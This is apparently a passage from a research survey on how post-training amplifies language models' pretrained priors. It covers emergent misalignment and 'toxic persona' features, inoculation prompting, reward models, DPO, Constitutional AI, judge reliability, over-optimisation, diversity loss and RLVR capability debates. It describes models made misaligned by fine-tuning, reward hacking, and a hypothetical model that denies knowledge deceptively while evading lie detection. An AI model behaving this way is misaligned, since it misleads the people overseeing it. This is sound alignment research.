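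Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad, even though tests found no misalignment at that level.

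The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens these personas because this is an easy way to make the bad answers more probable, which lowers the loss. The model then also shows the personas' other behaviour. If so, fine-tuning on bad examples is prior amplification that strengthens the wrong prior.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the text most closely linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

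For the Assistant itself, Marks and colleagues add evidence from Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations that separates Assistant-like behaviour from other characters. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people. The persona vectors described earlier support the same conclusion. Post-trained models do have some features of their own, often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions, but in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

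### Inoculation prompting

If an answer changes a model because of what it implies about a character, a different prompt should make the same answer harmless. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play. In the invented example, suppose the prompt asks for insecure code and all three programmers would then write it 95% of the time. Each is now equally likely to give a flawed answer, so seeing one leaves the careful programmer at 97%.

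Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tune the model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when the model is in use.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other topics. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

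Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. With insecure code, a prompt that described the code's flaws also worked, but neither a similar prompt that didn't mention them nor a meaningless string had that effect.

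Tan and colleagues explain the result in terms of surprise, which fits the derivative at the start of this section. If the prompt raises the probability of the demonstrated behaviour from 2% to 90%, the upward push on its score falls from 0.98 to 0.10, leaving little pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general. This explanation does not rely on the idea of characters, although a prompt has to draw on something the model already associates with the behaviour.

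They tested that condition by first teaching a small model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and they could not explain why.

Inoculation suppresses a trait without removing it. The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some system prompts brought the behaviour back, including one that mentioned only writing code. Inoculation prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

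### Rival explanations

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This is good evidence against the alternative explanation that fine-tuning causes misalignment only by wearing away a model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and they reject the idea of a general evil persona. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the base model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations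 of model and dataset.

Format also had a large effect. Rewriting the same content from requests for advice into programming tasks cut misalignment by about half. The direction in the activations that corresponds to misalignment differed between datasets. In Olmo, removing the direction found after training on bad medical advice reduced misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the one found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

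These results do show that the training data matter more than we would expect if the model had a single all-purpose persona. The correlation looks stronger than it otherwise might because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where it was highest. They also argue that a model told to be evil shows no such relation with distance. That is true on average across four models, but the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the contrast is less clear than it looks from the average. A persona that appears more readily in some contexts than in others would fit much of this evidence.

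Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the model's misalignment, and further training on risky answers no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on how easily it can be reversed.

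### How complete is the persona selection model?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. At the other, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, the network has a simple router that selects which character to run.

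Some of their own observations are hard to reconcile with the simplest version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a pleasant task and helping to poison a city's water. The model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's, yet it continued with the pleasant outcome 88% of the time and the poisoning outcome 1% of the time. Its base model usually predicted the two outcomes about equally often in such tests. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the model's other predictions, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

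Under the router view, a system could also deceive people even if none of the characters it simulates is dishonest. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial would be sincere, and a search for signs of lying in either character would find nothing.

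## Rewards from people and from AI judges

Demonstrations give a model only examples of good answers. In preference training, people or AI systems compare answers that a model has written, so training can also use the worse answer in each pair.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers first collect comparisons, in which a model writes two answers to a prompt and a judge marks the better one. Skywork v0.2 contains about 77,000 such pairs, and Unified Feedback contains about 850,000.

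Developers then train a reward model to turn these choices into scores. They usually start from an existing language model and change its last layer so that it outputs a single number, r(x,y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ) ) )

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the judge's choice. If answers about cleaners have rewards of 1 (good), 0 (indifferent) and −1 (harmful), the formula predicts that judges will prefer the good answer to the indifferent one 73% of the time and to the harmful one 88% of the time.

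The size of a gap in reward reflects how consistently judges agree, not how much the difference matters. If 95% of judges prefer a tidy layout and 88% prefer a safe answer to a poisonous one, the layout gets the larger gap. If the judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Many developers add a KL penalty, which makes the tilted distribution the ideal result.

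### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts by solving the tilting formula for the reward:

R(x,y) = β · log( q*(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the model being trained, q, and the starting model, p₀. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it is

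loss = log( 1 + exp( −β · [ log( q(w|x) / p₀(w|x) ) − log( q(l|x) / p₀(l|x) ) ] ) )

The algebra holds in the earlier example, where good and harmful answers were tilted with β at 0.25. The two logarithms are 3.31 and −4.69, so their difference is 8. Multiplying that by β gives 2, the original gap in reward.

DPO is simpler because the model doesn't have to write anything during training. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it stays the same if training divides both probabilities by ten. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. The pairs are also usually fixed in advance, so they may not resemble what the model writes later in training.

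### What rewards offer that demonstrations do not

Xiao argues in The Gradient that feedback on a model's own outputs is the most informative kind because it shows how good the model's best prediction is.

Graded scores make this feedback more useful. Suppose a wrong but unsure answer gets 0 in Xiao's scoring scheme from earlier, and the model is right with probability p. On average, a confident answer then scores 1 × p − 2 × (1 − p), or 3p − 2, and an unsure answer scores 0.5p, so the confident answer scores higher only when p is above 80%. The same scores would teach a knowledgeable model to be confident and an ignorant one to hedge, which no single demonstration could do.

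Xiao's other argument is that rewards make use of poor answers. In the three-token example, the first update on demonstrations raised the harmful share from 8% to 15%. With rewards and no KL penalty, the average update to each token's score is

p_k · ( R_k − average reward )

The average reward is −0.06 at the start, so the updates are +0.021 for good answers, +0.054 for indifferent ones and −0.075 for harmful ones. After one update, the share of harmful answers falls to 7.1%. The share of good answers also falls, from 2.0% to 1.96%, whereas one update on demonstrations raised it to 10.8%. Reinforcement learning is slow to strengthen answers the model rarely writes, which is a good reason to fine-tune on demonstrations first.

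### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace human judgements about harm with a model's own. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer against a written principle, then revised the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revised answers.

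The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers. A feedback model read each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The researchers scaled its probabilities for options A and B to add up to 100% and used them as a label, so 60% and 20% would become 75% and 25%. These labels replaced human choices about harm. Anthropic reported in *Claude's Constitution* that, in its own tests, the resulting model was both more helpful and more harmless than one trained on human feedback.

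Anthropic still uses a constitution, though differently. *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, explains that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers.

A general principle leaves a judge a lot of freedom in weighing one aim against another. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried to make that weighing visible. With help from a Claude model, they turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Before training, the model scored and ranked candidate answers, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict its rankings. They could then change a weight by hand, select the top-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tune the model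 on the selected answers.

Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three tested models towards conservative positions, including on political topics left out of training. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The weights can also correct a bias in the judgements. Penalising sycophancy, for example, made the models' answers depend much less on users' stated opinions. This method only selects among existing candidates, so it optimises the scores less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

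*Thomson* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with scored criteria on questions about contested issues in over 100 countries. Rewards rose during training on both moderately and strongly contentious questions, but a rising reward is weak evidence that the answers improved.

### Is judging easier than writing?

AI feedback relies on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true for sudoku, but for other tasks it depends on what the judge has to check.

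In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it, and the ability to recognise it lasted better than the ability to supply it during later training on unrelated facts. But when the models were trained on a changed answer, they gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct, so a model used as a judge after such a change would reward outdated answers.

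In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models write several stories per prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single attempts more than half the time, even when there were only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model. This supports the premise, though it relies on another AI judge.

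Other results go against it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which models were better at writing checks for software than at telling which checks were correct. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), the model QwQ-32B judged official test cases with up to 90% accuracy, but when models judged their own test cases, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones. This is a serious problem for self-judging, because a model is likely to have the same misconceptions when it judges as when it writes.

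The wording of the question can matter as much as the judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three AI judges to rate explanations of why a request had been denied. An explanation was valid if changing the facts it named would get the request approved, which a program could check. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They scored a valid explanation above an invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When one of the judges was asked instead what would happen if the named facts changed, it scored the valid explanation higher about 96% of the time. Developers without such a program to check the answers would have trouble knowing which question to ask.

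The name for this asymmetry, the "generation-verification gap", is confusing because it has two meanings. Motwani and colleagues use it for how much a model gains by choosing among its own answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses it for how often a correct answer is among the samples but the judge fails to choose it. A large gap is therefore good in the first sense and bad in the second. In the cleaners example, 100 samples include a good answer 87% of the time. If the judge picked a good one only 60% of the time, the gap in the second sense would be 27 points.

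### The judge's own priors

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so it has priors of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

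In an earlier study, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preferences, but one scored "Freedom" highest and the other "Love". Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities of the pretrained models. They also used the formula behind DPO to calculate the reward that would turn one model into another. For all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, the reward for turning the Gemma model into the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love".

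Preference data reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. About 100,000 comparisons offset most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and Qwen. In another developer's models, which were trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original network, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. The tests mostly concern single words, so they give little evidence of how much the bias would change a long answer.

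People's values also affect the rewards, even when no person compares answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers choose constitutional principles specific enough to encode some of their own preferences. A variant called Collective Constitutional AI takes its principles from a representative group. The AI judge still has to interpret those principles, so the designers, the annotators and the judge's pretraining data together determine what preference training amplifies.

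### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is reward hacking during training, where the reward model's scores keep rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. Even a small error in the reward model can cause it. Suppose the reward model scores everything correctly except the polished harmful answers from the best-of-n example, which make up one in a thousand answers and get 1.5 instead of −1. The table shows the ideal result of training as the KL penalty gets weaker.

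| β | Good answers | Harmful answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 13.7% | 2.9% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 45.6% | 16.9% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 52.3% | 31.9% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 1.44 | −0.76 |

The polished answers were rare in the base model, so a strong penalty keeps them rare, but they dominate when the penalty is weak. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the worst model.

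*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The divergence stays small when the trained model gives a little probability to an answer that was very unlikely before. If an answer has a prior probability of 10⁻¹² and the trained model gives it 1% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.22. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000, the average score rises by about 10, while the other 99% of answers are no better or worse than before. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can make the model that maximizes the penalized reward as good as one likes.

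Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using an AI judge that scored each one against a fixed list of criteria. The reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the base model's did not improve consistently. In repeated runs, this share levelled off at around 55% to 65%.

Their remedy changes both how stories are scored and which criteria they are scored on. A frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each story's reward is its share of wins. Every 100 steps the program adds a criterion. The new one gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. The win rate reached about 75% after 1,300 steps, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's 70.5% of the time. But on another writing test the new method scored 80.9 and the fixed list 80.3, so the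 size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

Motwani and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and colleagues showing that DPO's results also get worse when the model moves too far from its starting point.

### Loss of diversity

Even a perfect reward can make a model's answers less varied. Under the tilting formula, equally good answers keep their original ratio, so the rarer one stays rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that small differences in reward can have enormous effects. With a β of 0.001, which the paper calls common, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

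In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The ideal result would have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

The update rule suggests why. Suppose the model writes 1 in 60% of its attempts, 2 in 20% and something invalid in the rest. The average reward is 0.8, so the average update is 0.12 for 1 and 0.04 for 2. The more common answer therefore becomes even more common, although both are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not change. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's probability.

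GX-Chen and colleagues instead add a bonus for rare good answers. Their method takes the good answer z that is most likely under the base model and gives every other good answer y a reward of

R(z) + β · log( p₀(z|x) / p₀(y|x) )

If one-line warnings about cleaners are 19 times as common as good answers that explain the chemistry, the explanations get a bonus of 0.25 × log 19, or 0.74. Ideal training would then make the two equally common. With this bonus, many runs of the number experiment produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended questions, the better version of the method gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for both the base model and GRPO. By one measure, its answers still varied less in meaning than the base model's, so it only partly restored the variety.

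The judges may be part of the cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the base model finds likely:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log p₀(y|x)

Putting this into the tilting formula gives

q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x,y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

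When answers are equally good, this sharpens the distribution the same way power sampling does. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the 19-to-1 ratio of short warnings to chemical explanations becomes 361 to 1.

The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that the bias exists. But the estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't tell from them how strong the sharpening would be.

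The proposed remedy is to prompt the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a very common joke, but a typical reply to a request for five contains several different ones. In creative writing, this prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Post-training had therefore suppressed much of the variety without removing it.

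The method may work just as well without asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it covered 90% of the valid ones with the simpler request and 84% when asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the two requests performed about equally.

### Less human-like behaviour

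A base model imitates human writing, including the mistakes, so training it to be a better assistant might make it a worse model of people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (May 2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues reported that it does. They collected transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, covering 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers then measured the probability each language model gave to each person's actual responses.

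Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people less well than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, but in Qwen the effect of instruction training has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people.

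Each model's most likely response matched people's choices less often after post-training, so loss of diversity can't be the whole explanation. Sharpening the distribution alone would have left the most likely response unchanged. The drop was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and the researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human biases that a base model has learned. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the change comes from preference training.

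Prompting the models with a participant's age, nationality, education and other details did little to restore the resemblance, changing the results by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Further training worked better. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of these experiments, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better on tasks it had not seen. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, also found that pretrained models match the spread of human answers better than instruction-tuned ones, but follow instructions poorly. Fine-tuning on more than 40 datasets chosen for their varied answers improved both abilities.

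## Whether post-training adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning often makes language models far better at mathematics and programming. If prior amplification fully explains these gains, the base models could already solve the same problems, but less reliably. The alternative is that training sometimes adds abilities that the base model would not have shown with any prompt or any realistic number of extra samples.

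### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu call these possibilities capability elicitation and capability creation. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget of samples and search. Elicitation makes a behaviour already in that set more reliable, while creation adds a behaviour from outside it.

The definition needs a budget of attempts because a model gives almost every text some probability. If any nonzero chance of producing a correct solution counted as an ability, training could almost never add a new one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random choice would match a particular 100-token solution about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

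The boundary also depends on the sampling budget. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 attempts, someone who can draw only 100 samples is unlikely to see it, while someone who can draw a million almost certainly will. Li and Liu accept this and offer no single way to measure accessible support. They ask anyone who claims that training created a capability to explain how it did so.

They describe four regimes. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already behaves as developers want under ordinary sampling, and the training examples show the same behaviour. Much training in tone and format works this way. In tail reweighting, complete good answers are rare but turn up with enough sampling, as with the answers about cleaners, of which 2% were good. Training can then produce a huge gain without adding a new ability.

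Barrier-crossing discovery means finding answers that need a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in ten trillion attempts. But if a program can check each step and keep the correct ones, the model needs only about 20 attempts per step, or 200 in total. The finished proof can then serve as a training example. Li and Liu credit such gains to reward combined with search, because a model rewarded only for complete proofs would almost never receive a reward.

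In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour a probability of zero. Language models hardly ever give a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, so the category is more useful if it covers behaviour that appears neither in the training examples nor in the model's own attempts, which leaves training with nothing to copy or reward.

Whether training elicits an ability or creates one does not depend only on whether it uses supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning can contain answers the model would never have written, such as the bathroom calculation, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only strengthen answers the model already gives. Li and Liu therefore want researchers to compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers that a checker has approved. Such supervised training is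 called rejection fine-tuning when the model writes the answers itself.

### Checkable rewards and pass@k

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Using a program removes the reward model and its errors, but it can leave training with no signal. In GRPO, a problem contributes nothing to the update when every attempt at it fails, because every score then equals the group's average.

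Researchers usually measure what a model can reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A pass@k score is the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with nine or more attempts per problem, the base model scores higher, and with 100 it solves 93% of the problems on average, compared with 50% for the trained model.

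Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The post-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

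Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On programming tasks, a model is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers to two problems. The average probability per token was high, which suggested that the base model could have written the same solutions. This evidence is weaker, both because it covers only two problems and because an average barely reflects a single unlikely token. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, the base model would almost never write that solution, but the token raises perplexity, the measure they used, by only about 1.4%.

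The crossover itself does not follow from the tilting formula. With a perfect 0-or-1 reward, ideal training changes a success rate of p to

p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

which is never lower than p. Pass@k should then rise or stay the same for every k. When a trained model falls behind, it has lost correct answers that it used to give. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains the loss by supposing that the model tilts towards general strategies shared by many problems. It proves that, once strategies have become specialised enough, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem, and that the base model must overtake at large k if the losses reach the hardest problems. The evidence from Yue and colleagues therefore shows suppression as well as amplification, and a model could lose some abilities while gaining others.

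Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model beat its base model at every k they tried. Contrary to the usual view, the supervised training had expanded the range of problems the model could solve, while the reinforcement learning had not.

### One format from the data mixture wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, whereas Yue and colleagues could not see what their models had learned in pretraining. The mixtures included up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM has solutions in code, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

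Reinforcement learning on GSM8K quickly made the models write in just one of these formats. In a model with 150 million weights, TinyGSM's format became dominant during the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose most during this shift. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in ordinary language with little loss in pass@1.

Training usually moved a model to the format in which the base model was most accurate, but not always. One model initially used OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, and training still moved it to TinyGSM's. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with similar shares and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format, yet training moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's, and its accuracy suffered. A larger model, with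 a billion weights, moved to ordinary language, although that was the format it used least at the start.

These experiments are good evidence that pretraining determines which solutions are available to reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence on whether a model can learn to solve new problems within the format it settles on. Zhao and colleagues did find improvement within a format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM became more accurate, and models trained on GSM8K also improved on other mathematics tests.

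Rewards that carry no information can also improve a model, which is hard to explain except by amplification. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave answers random rewards between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics after this training on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one test and got worse on another. The researchers suggest that the model's most common answers receive the most random rewards, so training on a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do on those prompts.

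The same treatment cut a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model's score on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because a model that is right 86% of the time should not lose much when training strengthens its usual answers.

### New combinations of known skills

The case against pure amplification rests mainly on problems that combine several skills. However, in an early test, *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both.

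Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that the training had given the models no reason to combine anything. They wrote 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that identified the functions only by name, with a reward for the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

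Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on three-step problems stayed near zero. Training on two-step problems raised accuracy on three-step problems from about 5% to 30%, and on four-step problems from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-step problems raised three-step accuracy by less than one percentage point. The skill of combining operations also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. The model had learned the puzzle's separate operations but had never practised combining them in reinforcement learning.

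A rise from 5% to 30% could still be elicitation, because a model with a 5% chance on every three-step problem would solve 96% of them at least once in 64 attempts. More importantly, training greatly improved pass@k on harder problems where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary tests hide such gains by mixing these problems with many that the base model can already solve, an effect they call the "reranking illusion".

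Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reached a similar conclusion using questions about invented people. Each question required combining facts in the model's weights with facts in the prompt. Supervised training on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% when a question involved a relation missing from the training questions. Further reinforcement learning barely helped that model, but it helped much more when supervised training had taught the two skills separately. However, the model taught the skills separately could already answer 24% to 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning, so its rising accuracy does not by itself rule out amplification. Cheng and colleagues rely on a pass@k comparison to rule it out.

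The clearest evidence that post-training can add new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a small network on chains of simple symbol replacements and could check every step it wrote. Reinforcement learning first made the single replacements more reliable. The network then began to merge several replacements into one valid step, and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. With rejection fine-tuning, the network improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

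They then trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found short, valid solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Training greatly changed which solutions the model could find with any number of attempts between 16 and 1,024. The shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

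Models do not always learn to combine skills this way. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned two kinds of algebra problem did not improve when reinforcement learning required it to solve several in a row. It improved substantially if its supervised training had included some two-part problems, and the gains extended to problems with up to five parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on problems that chained four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice at combining functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

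The starting models may explain the difference. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model trained only on single functions could already solve some two-step problems, though always fewer than 25%. Reinforcement learning on two-step problems therefore probably had correct answers to reward from the start.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and later evidence is mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes a report that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. It also cites a count in which problems that only the trained model could solve made up 0–1% of two mathematics tests, with up to 1,024 attempts. In the paper's own analysis, the gain in pass@1 comes mostly from finishing answers and from greater reliability, and rarely from solving problems the model could not solve before.

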